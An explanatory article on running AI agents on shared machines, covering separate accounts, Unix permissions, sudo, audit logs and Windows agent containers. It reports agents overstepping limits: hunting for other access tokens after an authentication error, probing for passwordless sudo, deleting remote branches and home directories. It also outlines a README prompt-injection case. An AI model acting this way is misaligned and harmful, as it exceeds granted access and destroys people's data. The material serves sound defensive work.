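# AI agents on shared machines: accounts, sudo, separate instances and separate repositories

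## How an AI agent acts on a machine that people share

An AI agent is a language model and a program that runs it in a loop, carrying out the commands the model generates, such as shell commands and file edits. A shared machine is a computer or cluster that several people, several agents, or both use at the same time, such as a laboratory server, a university cluster or a team's development machine. Operating systems have kept users of the same machine out of each other's files since the timesharing services of the 1960s, and the same rules apply to agents. The rules apply to accounts and are based on the idea that an account's holder is responsible for what happens under it, but when an agent uses the account, the holder no longer chooses each command.

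### One turn of an agent

The model takes in text and puts out text. The program around it, which developers call the harness, does everything else. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), which describes how OpenAI gave its models a computer to work on, states that the model proposes a command but cannot execute it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. A person asks for an architecture diagram in the file README.md. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note of the current directory and, at the end, the person's message, and sends it over the network to the model. The model replies with a request to use the "shell" tool to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness starts a new process on the local machine to run that command,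 appends the output to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and then the person can type again.

A single request can set off a good deal of activity. In the worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a person types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", and the agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. The person named none of those steps. (Anthropic counts each round trip between model and tools as a turn, and so does this account; Bolin uses the word for the whole journey from request to final message.)

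The agent's commands run on the shared machine, but the model usually runs somewhere else, so whatever the agent reads is sent there as part of the next prompt. Bolin notes that users can configure the address to which Codex sends its prompts, so a laboratory could point it at its own server. Without such a setup, giving a colleague permission to read a file also lets the colleague's agent read it and send what it read to an outside company.

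### What the operating system checks

Every process (running program) on Linux has numeric user and group IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, uses these IDs to decide what the process may do. A process that starts another passes on copies of its IDs.

Suppose Ana logs in to her laboratory's server, where her account has user ID 1004. Her shell, the program that reads her typed commands, runs under that ID. When she starts an agent from the shell, its harness runs under the same ID, and so does `cat` when the harness starts it to read a file. When `cat` tries to open the file, the kernel compares the ID and Ana's group memberships with the file's permissions. The check is the same whether Ana typed the command, an old script of hers issued it, or a language model chose it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to the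 company's coding agent, states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." A harness may add its own checks, such as a prompt for a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs, but the account's permissions still apply.

Besides file access, user IDs determine which processes a program may send signals to, including the signal that ends a process. An agent running under Ana's account can kill the computation she started yesterday, but not one that belongs to her colleague Ben.

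For files, the command `ls -l` prints the permissions, one line per file:

```
-rw-r----- 1 ana genomics 48210 Dec  1 09:14 results.csv
```

GNU's *What information is listed* gives the order of the fields as file type, permission bits, number of hard links (names that point to the same file), owner, group, size, time of last modification and file name. The first hyphen marks an ordinary file; a directory would have a `d`. The next nine characters are three sets of three, with `r` for reading, `w` for writing and `x` for executing. The Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)* explains that the first set applies when the process's user ID matches the file's owner. The second applies to other processes that belong to the file's group, and the third to everyone else. Ana can therefore read and change `results.csv`, members of the group `genomics` can read it, and other users can do neither. If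 Ben belongs to `genomics`, his agent can read the file too.

Deleting a file changes the directory that lists it, so it requires permission to write to the directory, not to the file. If members of `genomics` can write to the directory, Ben's agent can delete `results.csv` even if it can't edit the file. An administrator can prevent this by setting the directory's restricted deletion flag, or sticky bit, which generally lets only a file's owner delete it. The flag appears as a `t` at the end of the directory's permissions.

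Root, the administrator account, has user ID 0 and bypasses all permission restrictions on files on a traditional Unix system, according to Debian's *path_resolution(7)*. Linux divides root's authority into separate powers that an administrator can grant individually, but a process with user ID 0 ordinarily has the ones that override file permissions. An agent that can use sudo, the program that lets a permitted account run commands as root, may therefore be able to open `results.csv` regardless of the file's nine permission letters.

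### Tenants and trust boundaries

A tenant is a person, team or agent whose files and processes the machine is supposed to protect from others on it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that gave the field much of its vocabulary, distinguishes unauthorised reading, unauthorised changes and unauthorised denial of use. On a laboratory server, these might be a look at an unpublished draft, an overwritten results file, and a runaway job that fills the disk so that nobody else can save anything. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. That describes an agent rather well, because it has a valid account and, usually, a real task.

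They call whatever holds permissions a *principal*, or the unit of accountability. Ana and an agent on her account are one principal. If a file disappears, a log that records only accounts will show Ana's account whether she or the agent removed it.

A trust boundary surrounds a group of people who are assumed to trust each other, and something has to enforce access across it. Four researchers who regularly edit each other's scripts may be inside one boundary, while another department's users on the same cluster are outside it. People decide where the boundary goes, and the kernel can enforce it only through the accounts and permissions they set up. If the four researchers all log in through one account, the kernel can't enforce a boundary between them, even if they later want one.

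A boundary that worked well between people may work less well once they use agents. A group that makes its directories writable for all members relies on their judgement. It trusts Ben, for example, to know which folders are Ana's and leave them alone. That doesn't justify relying in the same way on what Ben's agent infers from a folder's name. Stricter separation takes effort, however, and users still share parts of the system. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism common to several users is a potential path for information between them. Complete isolation closes that path, but they observed that each user might then as well have a private computer.

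### Least privilege

In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", a principle that most advice about agents repeats. Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents, since an accident can reach only as far as the privileges of the program in which it happens. They added that fewer programs need auditing when somebody misuses a privilege. They used an airline as an example of dividing authority by job. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline withholds the list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to someone at the right level.

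Limiting an agent to the permissions its job needs requires someone to describe the job beforehand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an agent with an Android app. The app does a fixed set of things, its developer lists the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the list is too long. An agent has no such code to read. Its task is given in ordinary language and can change in the next sentence. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing code, that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy is out of date. Wiping the agent's memory before deriving a new policy is secure but loses what the agent has learned.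 Keeping the memory means deciding on permissions while the agent's context contains text from strangers.

When an agent on a Unix machine is told to "fix the failing tests", the files it needs depend on which tests fail, and nobody knows that until the agent has run them. Even detailed instructions don't fully determine what an agent will do. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines general-purpose agents that users extend with "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a kind of task. It reports that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

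Least privilege is still useful for agents, though it is hard to match an agent's permissions exactly to its task. Nobody can list in advance the files a repair will touch, but an administrator can confine the agent to one project directory, or deny it root, before knowing the task. Most of the arrangements in later sections are coarse limits of this kind, and the coarser the limit, the more of people's work the agent can reach.

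### The confused deputy

A program that has only the authority it needs can still misuse that authority on behalf of someone who has less. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story he called "nearly true" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into executable form, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name entered it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

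Hardy found problems with the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any file in SYSX, but somebody with proper access might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but someone would have to amend the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. He thought the compiler drew authority from two sources, its caller and its own licence, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. His remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The caller would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, so a caller without a token for the billing file could not direct debugging output there.

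Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, find the same problem in agents, because the model that chooses an action, the person who asked for it, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. They count prompt injection as a variant of this problem. Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a user outside `genomics` could leave a README file in a public directory with an instruction for agents to copy `results.csv` to a place where everyone can read it. That user cannot open `results.csv`, but Ana's agent can. If the agent follows the instruction, the kernel will allow the copy because the request comes from Ana's account.

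Hardy's remedy only partly applies here. His compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could assign the right token to each. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of the README in the same stretch of text. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way. Giving such an agent fewer tokens limits the access it can give away, but it can still be wrong about whose instructions it is following.

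### Four causes of harmful actions

Much of the harm an agent can do involves no prompt injection or other attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and gives examples from the company's internal incident log.

Overeager behaviour explains most of those examples. The agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. One agent met an authentication error halfway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "clean up old branches", began deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

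An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may take a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for its own. In a similar case from the log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the queue and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been another person's. This could happen on any cluster.

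The other two reasons are prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen a misaligned model in practice when it published the list. It gave no rates for any of the four reasons, so readers can learn from the log that such things happen, but little about how often.

How strong a barrier has to be depends on why the agent might cross it. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a mechanism users can deliberately bypass may prevent mistakes but has little value as protection. An instruction to leave Ben's directory alone is such a mechanism. It may be enough against an honest mistake, but the agent that hunted for tokens after an error was already looking for a way past an obstacle on its user's behalf, and an agent under an attacker's influence might do the same against its user. File permissions on Ben's directory protect it in all three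 cases, provided that the agent has neither root nor Ben's credentials. They do not protect Ana's own files if the agent runs as Ana.

### Four arrangements

People who put agents on shared machines have four basic arrangements to choose from, and they can combine some of them.

- An agent can run under the person's own account, with access to everything that person can reach.
- It can have an account of its own, so that file permissions and logs can tell it apart from the person.
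- It can have a separate instance, meaning a virtual machine, a container or a physical host that serves one tenant or one trust boundary.
- It can have a separate copy of the repository, the project's code and its history, and exchange changes with people through the version-control program git, while perhaps still running on the same machine as everyone else.

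## Whether the agent uses a person's account or its own

By default, an agent runs under the account of the person who starts it, as Ana's does on the laboratory's server. On Windows, too, a program ordinarily inherits the permissions of the account that launched it, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, and this includes PowerShell or Python when an agent calls it. On Linux, giving the agent its own account takes about ten commands. How much protection this provides depends on the details of those commands and on what else the machine leaves open to every account.

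### What an agent inherits

Illuminated Computing's *My Claude Code Setup* (2026) lists what a developer's account, `paul`, gave access to. It held credentials for Amazon's cloud and for Kubernetes clusters, SSH keys, access to GitHub, and files of secrets from dozens of customers. Scripts in his home directory joined VPNs and logged in to databases. His browser was logged in to many sites, and his mail program could send as him. If he had typed his sudo password recently, sudo commands would run without it.

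People usually protect an SSH key by making its file readable only by its owner. This stops Ben from reading Ana's key, but it doesn't stop Ana's agent, because the agent's processes run under her user ID. The agent in Anthropic's incident log that hit an authentication error and then searched for access tokens needed no special access to do so.

An agent using Ana's account can also delete anything Ana owns. The command `rm -rf` removes a directory and everything under it without a confirmation prompt.

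### The home directory deleted in August 2026

In *Bad news*, a thread posted on 26 August, Guillemot (2026) described losing a development machine this way. The agents he ran on it kept leaving gigabytes of files in `/tmp`, the directory for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to build a mechanism that would give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and clear it out over time. Fable warned that an agent left open for a week might lose files it was still using, and wrote a script to detect agents still running. Guillemot replied that the script felt over-complicated.

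Fable then started an adversarial review of its own design, which Guillemot hadn't asked for. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and each time the session fell back to another model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 found that a symbolic link in `/tmp` (a file that points somewhere else) could lead the cleanup to delete data outside `/tmp`. So it wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`, and tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory. Afterwards, little was left on the machine except the agents' session logs and the junk in `/tmp` that he had wanted to remove.

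Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives the size of the loss and describes the last step somewhat differently. In its account, the check worked and flagged both `/tmp` and the home directory as dangerous targets. The deletion happened after the test, when the cleanup reused the variable name the test had used for its target. Guillemot stopped the process too late. Tom's Hardware also speculates that Fable might have caught the mistake if the session had stayed on it.

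A downgrade plays no part in OpenAI's explanation of similar losses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. It happened most often when people ran Codex with full access and no sandbox, and the model tried to redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the account's home directory, to point to a temporary one. It then deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux didn't give the commands, but it is an easy slip to make in a shell:

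```
HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `HOME` only for that command, so `HOME` is `/home/ana` again on the second line. In an earlier and simpler case, from December 2025, Claude Code ran a command that deleted most of a user's Mac. The command, reproduced in Willison (2025), listed three project folders for removal and then `~/`, the shell's abbreviation for the home directory.

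A separate account would most likely have saved the files in Guillemot's home directory. `HOME` would have pointed to the agent's home directory, so the faulty cleanup would have deleted that instead. The kernel would also have blocked any command to delete Guillemot's directory by name, as long as other accounts had no write permission there. But the agent's own files would still have been lost, including any work it had not yet copied elsewhere. On a machine where agents do much of the programming, that could be most of a week's work.

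The job he had set also involves files owned by several accounts. With the restricted deletion flag on `/tmp`, an ordinary account can delete only its own files there, so a script that cleans up after several agent accounts would probably run as root. A bug in that script could delete every home directory on the machine. The same bug would also have deleted his own files if he had run the finished script from his own terminal.

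Guillemot got most of his data back because many files were on GitHub and Codex pieced others together from git, session logs, worktrees and `/tmp`. According to Tom's Hardware, he had no daily backup, which is still needed when the agent has its own account.

### Setting up a second account

Suppose Ana wants an agent to work on a project called `assay`. She, or an administrator, creates the account `ana-ai`, closes her home directory, and puts the project where both accounts can reach it:

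```
sudo useradd --create-home --shell /bin/bash ana-ai
chmod 700 /home/ana
sudo groupadd assay
sudo usermod --append --groups assay ana
sudo usermod --append --groups assay ana-ai
sudo mkdir /srv/assay
sudo chown ana:assay /srv/assay
sudo chmod 2750 /srv/assay
```

The numbers after `chmod` are permission modes. Each of the last three digits covers one class of user (owner, group, everyone else) and is the sum of the permissions granted: 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Mode 700, often written 0700, therefore gives full access to Ana and none to other accounts. On a directory, execute permission lets an account reach the contents, so a home directory closed to other accounts keeps them out of every file inside it, even if a file's own mode would allow access. For the same reason, the project can't stay in `/home/ana`.

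Mode 2750 lets Ana change the project directory, lets members of `assay` list it and pass through it, and keeps everyone else out. The leading 2 is the *setgid bit*, which gives new files the directory's group instead of their creator's main group. New subdirectories inherit the bit. Without it, files that Ana added would belong to her own group, and the agent would have only the access those files gave to everyone.

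Ana then starts the agent from a fresh login, with `su - ana-ai` or `sudo -iu ana-ai`. If she forgets the hyphen in the first command, `su` passes on most of her environment variables, some of which may contain access tokens.

So far the agent can read the project but can't change it. If Ana changes the mode to 2770, the agent can write there too, but whether Ana can edit the files it creates depends on the *umask*, a setting in each process that removes permissions from new files. Programs usually request mode 666, which lets everyone read and write the file. A common umask of 022 removes write permission for the group and everyone else, leaving 644. A script that `ana-ai` creates then belongs to `ana-ai`, and Ana can read it but not edit it. A umask of 002 on both accounts fixes this, provided that every program started from either account keeps it.

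An *access control list* (ACL) is more dependable. It adds permissions for named accounts or groups to the usual three sets, and a directory can have a default list that new files inherit:

```
sudo setfacl --modify default:group:assay:rwx /srv/assay
```

Linux ignores the umask where a default list exists, so new files in the directory are open to both accounts unless a program asks for tighter permissions. Existing files need their own entries. A file that Ana moves in from elsewhere on the same disk keeps its old group and permissions. This is a common reason for an agent to report that it can't open a file that Ana can.

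Write access to the project includes deletion, though, so with mode 2770 the agent could remove Ana's files from `/srv/assay`, and only her home directory would be safe. The tool sucoder is more cautious. It runs the agent under a separate account that can read the person's repository but not write to it, and gives the agent a copy to work in.

### What the second account can still reach

Ana can check the arrangement by searching the disk as the agent:

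```
sudo -u ana-ai find /home /srv /data -readable 2>/dev/null
sudo -u ana-ai find /home /srv /data -writable 2>/dev/null
```

On an old laboratory server, both lists may be long. With a umask of 022, everyone on the machine can read every new file unless a directory above it is closed. Ana's 0700 mode protects only her own files. If Ben's home directory has mode 0755, which was once a common default, her agent can read his drafts. Windows has the same gap, since agent accounts can reach any folder that is open to all authenticated users, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

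Every account can write to `/tmp`. The restricted deletion flag stops the agent from deleting Ana's temporary files but not from reading them, and many analysis programs leave intermediate results in `/tmp` with ordinary permissions. The flag doesn't limit space either, so separate agent accounts wouldn't resolve Guillemot's original complaint unless an administrator set quotas.

An agent with its own account can still get too much access through group membership. If an administrator adds the agent's account, `ana-ai`, to the `genomics` group so that the agent can read one dataset, the agent can also delete files from every directory that `genomics` can write to. Creating a new group for each project avoids this.

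A notebook server or database that accepts local connections without a password will accept the agent's, whichever account the agent uses, because the kernel doesn't compare user IDs when a program connects to a network port on the same computer. The agent then works with the service's permissions, another case of Hardy's confused deputy. In PostgreSQL, if an administrator chooses the `trust` method for local connections, any account can connect as any database user, including the superuser. The `peer` method checks that the account's name matches the database user's.

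A separate account for the agent doesn't protect Ana if she runs the agent's code under her own. Suppose the agent edits a test script in its own copy of the repository, and Ana copies the change over and runs the tests from her terminal. The script runs under her user ID with access to all her keys, and file permissions don't prevent this because she started it. She can run the agent's code under the agent's account until she has read it, but in practice people run tests to decide whether code is worth reading.

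### Four versions in use

Paul treats Claude as a co-worker with its own login. Claude's account has settings files like his but no secrets, and Paul's home directory has mode 0700. Claude also has its own PostgreSQL users and databases for development and testing, and none of those users has superuser rights. When a task needs sudo, Claude asks Paul. He opens a terminal tab, switches to Claude's account and works in a session with a yellow status bar, which shows him whose shell he is typing in.

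The agent's SSH key has a password that only Paul types, and Paul does the pushing and pulling. Many of the agent's repositories also list a second address, `ssh://paul@localhost`, which the two use to exchange unfinished work. This is convenient but needs some care, because SSH logs in to Paul's account. If the agent could log in without Paul typing a password, it could normally run commands as Paul, and the agent's separate account would protect very little.

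In *Sandbox Coding Agents with a Separate User Account*, another developer, joshtronic, describes moving his agents out of his own account, mainly to keep them from finding privileged credentials. He gives them access to his files as they need it, mostly read-only. He has also seen an agent check "on numerous occasions" whether it could use sudo without a password. The separate account didn't prevent these checks, but they could succeed only if someone had given the account passwordless sudo.

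The program agent-as-unix-user automates the set-up on Linux. Its documentation, *A⁴U²*, compares the method to Android, which gives each app its own user ID. The program creates an account and a group, adds the person to the group, and sets mode 2770 and a default ACL on the agent's home directory so that the person and the agent can both edit what either creates there. The agent cannot access the person's own home directory, except for folders that the person exposes as read-only or writable. The program prints each command before running it, so an administrator can see what it changes.

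To run something as the agent, the person uses a helper program that starts with root privileges, drops the person's group memberships, switches to the agent's user ID, and discards all environment variables except the two for language and terminal type. The helper sits in the agent's home directory, where the agent could replace it with another program and wait for the person to run it. To prevent that, agent-as-unix-user compares the helper's fingerprint with a stored one before each use.

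The documentation also has a recipe that caps the agent at one and a half processor cores and 16 GB of memory, which is useful on a shared server. Linux applies the cap to the account's own login sessions. A process that only switches account can remain in the session of the person who started it, where the cap may not apply, so it's worth checking that the cap takes effect.

The fourth tool, sucoder, differs from these mainly in that it keeps the person's repository read-only from the start. Paul and agent-as-unix-user let the person decide which project folders the agent may change.

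### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft has built separate accounts for agents into Windows. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced them for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and works on local files. The agent gets a standard account, without administrator rights, and a person can share files with it much as they would with another person who uses the same PC. The agent works in an "agent workspace", a separate Windows session with its own desktop.

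The feature is off by default in the preview. Only an administrator can turn it on, and Microsoft notes that this enables it for every user of the device. An agent can then request access to six folders in the person's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview builds, turning on the feature gave agents read and write access to all six, and the only way to revoke this was to turn the feature off. In builds from December 2025, the person chooses for each agent whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it.

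The agent can't access the rest of the profile, where programs keep their settings and credentials. This is good protection against an agent that searches for tokens, but weaker protection against a mistaken deletion, since many people keep most of their important files in Documents and on the Desktop.

A person's consent can also give more software access to their files than they intended. Copilot and similar apps can call on tool servers, small programs that give an agent access to other software. According to Microsoft's pre-release documentation, these servers run under a separate agent account and have no access to the person's files or credentials by default. But when the person grants file access to an app, every server the app uses gets it. If one server needs the Documents folder to file an invoice, a weather server in the same app can read that folder too. Contained servers can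 also use the internet.

Agent workspaces were still experimental in October 2026, IlSoftware.it reported, but a broader Microsoft system had moved past that stage. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) lets developers list the files and network addresses an agent may use, and the operating system enforces the list. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) presented MXC in June. At that time, Microsoft warned in its code repository that some policies were too permissive and that nobody should treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. MXC became generally available on 7 October with the announcement *Microsoft Execution Containers*.

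Only one kind of MXC container for Windows programs, the *session container*, gives the agent a separate account. It also gives the agent its own desktop and clipboard. A *process container* restricts particular programs inside the person's own session, and Microsoft recommends it for coding agents because it responds faster. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses process containers. So a coding agent that supports MXC may well run without a separate account.

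MXC also doesn't cover every agent on the machine. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* pointed out that it works only in apps whose developers have built it in. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot supported it by October, and support in Claude Code was still to come.

### Telling the agent's actions from the person's

If `results.csv` disappears from `/srv/assay`, a separate account for the agent can give Ana some help in finding out whether she, Ben or the agent removed it.

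The process list is the simplest way to see which account a running process belongs to. `ps -eo user,pid,args` prints the account, process number and command line of every process. If two copies of the same analysis are using up the memory, the first column shows which one belongs to `ana-ai`, and an administrator can stop it without killing Ana's. File ownership is still there after the process ends, but it is less informative. The owner is normally the account that created the file, so Ana's file still belongs to her if the agent edits it in place, and a deleted file has no owner to look up.

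For deletions the machine needs audit records, which Linux writes only if an administrator has asked for them beforehand. These two commands record changes under the project directory and print the records later:

```
sudo auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/srv/assay -F perm=wa -k assay
sudo ausearch -k assay -i
```

Each record includes the program, the time and two identities. The user ID (`uid`) is the account the process was using when it acted. The login ID (`auid`) is the account that originally logged in, and it normally stays the same when somebody switches account with `su` or `sudo`. Together they can show both the agent and the person who started it:

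| How the command came to run | Login ID | User ID |
|---|---|---|
| Ana types it in her own terminal | ana | ana |
| Her agent runs it on her account | ana | ana |
| The agent runs it as `ana-ai`, started with `su` from Ana's session | ana | ana-ai |
| The agent runs it as `ana-ai`, after a direct SSH login | ana-ai | ana-ai |
| The agent runs it as `ana-ai`, as a service started at boot | unset | ana-ai |
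| Any researcher or agent runs it on a shared login called `lab` | lab | lab |

The first two rows are identical, so the records can't separate an agent from the person whose account it inherits. A shared login is worse, because the records can't separate the people either. The address each person connected from may help, but not when two agents run in the same session. A laboratory that wants only one agent account for everybody can keep some accountability if people log in as themselves and then switch to it, since the login ID still shows who switched. However, the agents could read and delete each other's files.

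Even with separate accounts, an action recorded under the agent's account may be the person's. The agent can't act as Ana, but Ana can switch to `ana-ai` and delete the file herself, and the record will look much as it would if the agent had deleted it. Paul routinely types commands in Claude's account. The local account name also doesn't carry over to other services. Paul added the agent's key to his own GitHub profile, so GitHub treats a push made with that key as his.

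Microsoft's security goals include "non-repudiation", which requires everything an agent does to be observable and distinguishable from what a user does. A related principle calls for a tamper-evident audit log. Session containers come close to non-repudiation by design, because Windows gives the agent a local or cloud identity and attributes the container's activity to it. For coding agents that stay in the person's session, Windows can instead tag the processes that an agent starts, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*.

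The company had not finished this work by October 2026. *Microsoft Execution Containers* said only that Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, would "soon" help distinguish agent activity from user activity.

None of these records show why the agent acted. An audit record can show that `ana-ai` ran `rm` at 09:14, but not whether Ana asked for it or the agent got the instruction from a README. To find that out, somebody also has to keep the harness's session log, preferably where the agent can't delete it.

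### The cost in everyday work

A separate account interferes with ordinary work, mostly where people and agents share things. Programs that Ana installed in her home directory aren't available to `ana-ai`, so someone has to install them again. *A⁴U²* lists this as both a drawback and a protection. If both accounts used one writable copy of a tool, the agent could alter it and wait for Ana to run it.

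File ownership causes smaller, more frequent annoyances, and default ACLs fix most of them. Git also refuses by default to work in a repository that belongs to another account, because the repository's settings can make git run programs. Ana can mark the repository as safe, but any such programs would then run under her account.

Separate accounts are harder to use with desktop programs. An agent built into a code editor runs under whichever account opened the editor, and a program under another account can't normally draw windows on Ana's screen. She can allow this on X11, Linux's older display system, but the program can then usually read what she types in other windows. A safer way is to have the editor connect to `ana-ai` over SSH, as if to a remote machine, so that the agent's commands run under that account. Windows avoids the problem by giving the agent its own desktop, but in the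 preview, PCs wouldn't go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and people who tried to shut down saw a warning that someone else was still using the PC.

An agent whose permissions are too narrow may also get stuck because it can't open a file it needs. MXC has a mode that allows and records forbidden operations, so a developer can see what a task uses before enforcing the rules. According to Clubic, these records are available only for process containers on Windows. On Linux, Ana will mostly rely on error messages to find out which permissions a task needs.

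Even so, both developers who described their set-ups run their agents without approval prompts, and say they are willing to because of the separate account. Paul finds the prompts too tedious to use at all. He set everything up once, has worked this way for months and likes it. joshtronic found unexpectedly that his personal shell shortcuts no longer confused the agents. Both liked the arrangement enough to write about it, so their experience is weak evidence of how it would work in a laboratory of twenty. It does suggest that on a single programmer's machine, a separate account takes work mostly at the start, whereas prompts interrupt every day.

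Paul's biggest annoyance is Docker, which runs programs in containers. Accounts normally get access to it by joining the `docker` group, but he won't add Claude's account because membership gives much the same power as root. Docker has a mode that works without root, which he hasn't tried. If that fails, he expects to give Claude one of his spare computers.

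## What sudo and other administrator rights give an agent

The separate account Ana set up for her agent protects other people's files only while the agent can't act as root. The usual way to act as root on Linux is sudo, and Paul's agent has to ask him whenever a task needs it. Paul could avoid these requests by adding one line to a configuration file to give the agent its own sudo rights.

### From request to root process

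Suppose `ana-ai` has changed the code of the project's web server and has to restart it. Restarting a system service normally requires root, so the agent runs `sudo systemctl restart assay-web.service`. The sudo program file belongs to root and has its set-user-ID bit set, so the kernel runs it as root no matter who starts it. Sudo then checks whether the caller is allowed to run the command as root.

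The rules are in `/etc/sudoers`, a file that only root can change. According to Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)*, each rule has the form "who where = (as_whom) what". This one covers the restart:

```
ana-ai labserver = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/systemctl restart assay-web.service
```

Read aloud, it means that the account `ana-ai`, on the machine `labserver`, may run this one `systemctl` command as root without giving a password. Field by field:

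- `ana-ai` is the account that makes the request. A name that begins with `%` would stand for a whole group.
- `labserver` is the machine where the rule applies, which matters if several machines use copies of the same file.
- `(root)` is the account that will run the command. An administrator can name a less powerful one here.
- `NOPASSWD:` turns off the password check for the commands that follow.
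- The rest is the command's full path and its arguments. If the rule gave only the path, the agent could add any arguments, including ones that stop other services. The word `ALL` stands for every command.

If several rules match, sudo applies the last one, even if an earlier one is more specific.

Without `NOPASSWD`, sudo asks for the caller's password, not root's. For the next five minutes, or 15 on Debian, it accepts further commands without asking again, according to Debian's *SUDO(8)*. By default, this applies only in the same terminal. If Ana has just used sudo and starts an agent under her own account in that terminal, the agent may be able to use sudo too, depending on how its harness starts commands. Running `sudo -k` before starting the agent makes sudo ask for the password again.

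Sudo's password check works badly for agents. A harness often runs commands without a terminal, in which case sudo cannot prompt for a password and exits with an error. The `ana-ai` account also has no password, so an administrator who wants an agent to use sudo overnight will usually write `NOPASSWD`. Ana could type her own password into the conversation, but the harness would send it to the model's provider with the next prompt, and it would remain in the session log.

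Once a request passes, sudo writes a log entry like this:

```
Dec  5 02:14:41 labserver sudo: ana-ai : TTY=unknown ; PWD=/srv/assay ;
    USER=root ; COMMAND=/usr/bin/systemctl restart assay-web.service
```

The log entry gives the account that ran sudo, its terminal (unknown here because the harness didn't provide one), the working directory, the account the command will run as, and the command. Finally, sudo changes the user and group IDs to root's, replaces most of the environment variables and starts `systemctl`.

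Sudo also logs refusals. When joshtronic's agents checked whether they could use sudo without a password, each attempt would normally have left an entry. If the agent told sudo not to prompt, the entry lists "a password is required" as the reason. An administrator can search for that phrase to find which agents have tried.

### What full sudo changes for everyone else

The broadest rule, `ana-ai ALL = (ALL) NOPASSWD: ALL`, lets `ana-ai` run any command as any account on any machine that uses the sudoers file. This removes most of the benefit of giving the agent a separate account.

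Ben has closed his home directory with mode 0700 and made his SSH key readable only by himself. Neither setting stops root, so Ana's agent can now read his drafts and use his key to log in to other machines. Keeping the files on a separate file server may not help. Many file servers refuse requests from another machine's root account, but root can switch to Ben's account, and the server then treats the request as his. Debian's ordinary examples of sudo use include listing another user's home directory this way.

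Sudo also lets an agent exceed limits on processes and disk space. By default, a command run with sudo gets the resource limits of the account it switches to, and root usually has none. Disk quotas don't apply to root either. The common Linux file system ext4 normally reserves a few per cent of the disk for root, so that system services can still write when users have filled the rest. A runaway job under sudo can use up this reserve, after which logins and logging may fail for everybody.

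Much of the damage done by an agent with administrator rights could come from sensible maintenance. An agent that restarts the machine to finish a kernel upgrade ends every computation running on it. An agent that upgrades a shared library for Ana's project may break an analysis that Ben is halfway through.

Finally, administrator rights make the machine's own logs less reliable. Normally sudo records only the command it starts itself, so if the agent uses it to open a root shell, the log shows the shell but not the commands run inside it. According to the project's blog (Sudo, 2022), version 1.9.8 added logging for those inner commands, and users can subvert recordings of whole sessions. The kernel's audit records would also cover the shell, but root can switch auditing off and delete the files. An agent asked to free up disk space may well start by deleting old logs, without meaning to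 hide anything.

A copy of sudo's log on another machine is safer, because root on `labserver` can't delete entries that have already arrived there unless it also has access to that machine. Since version 1.9, sudo can be set to send its entries to a log server, and by default it then won't run commands if it can't reach one.

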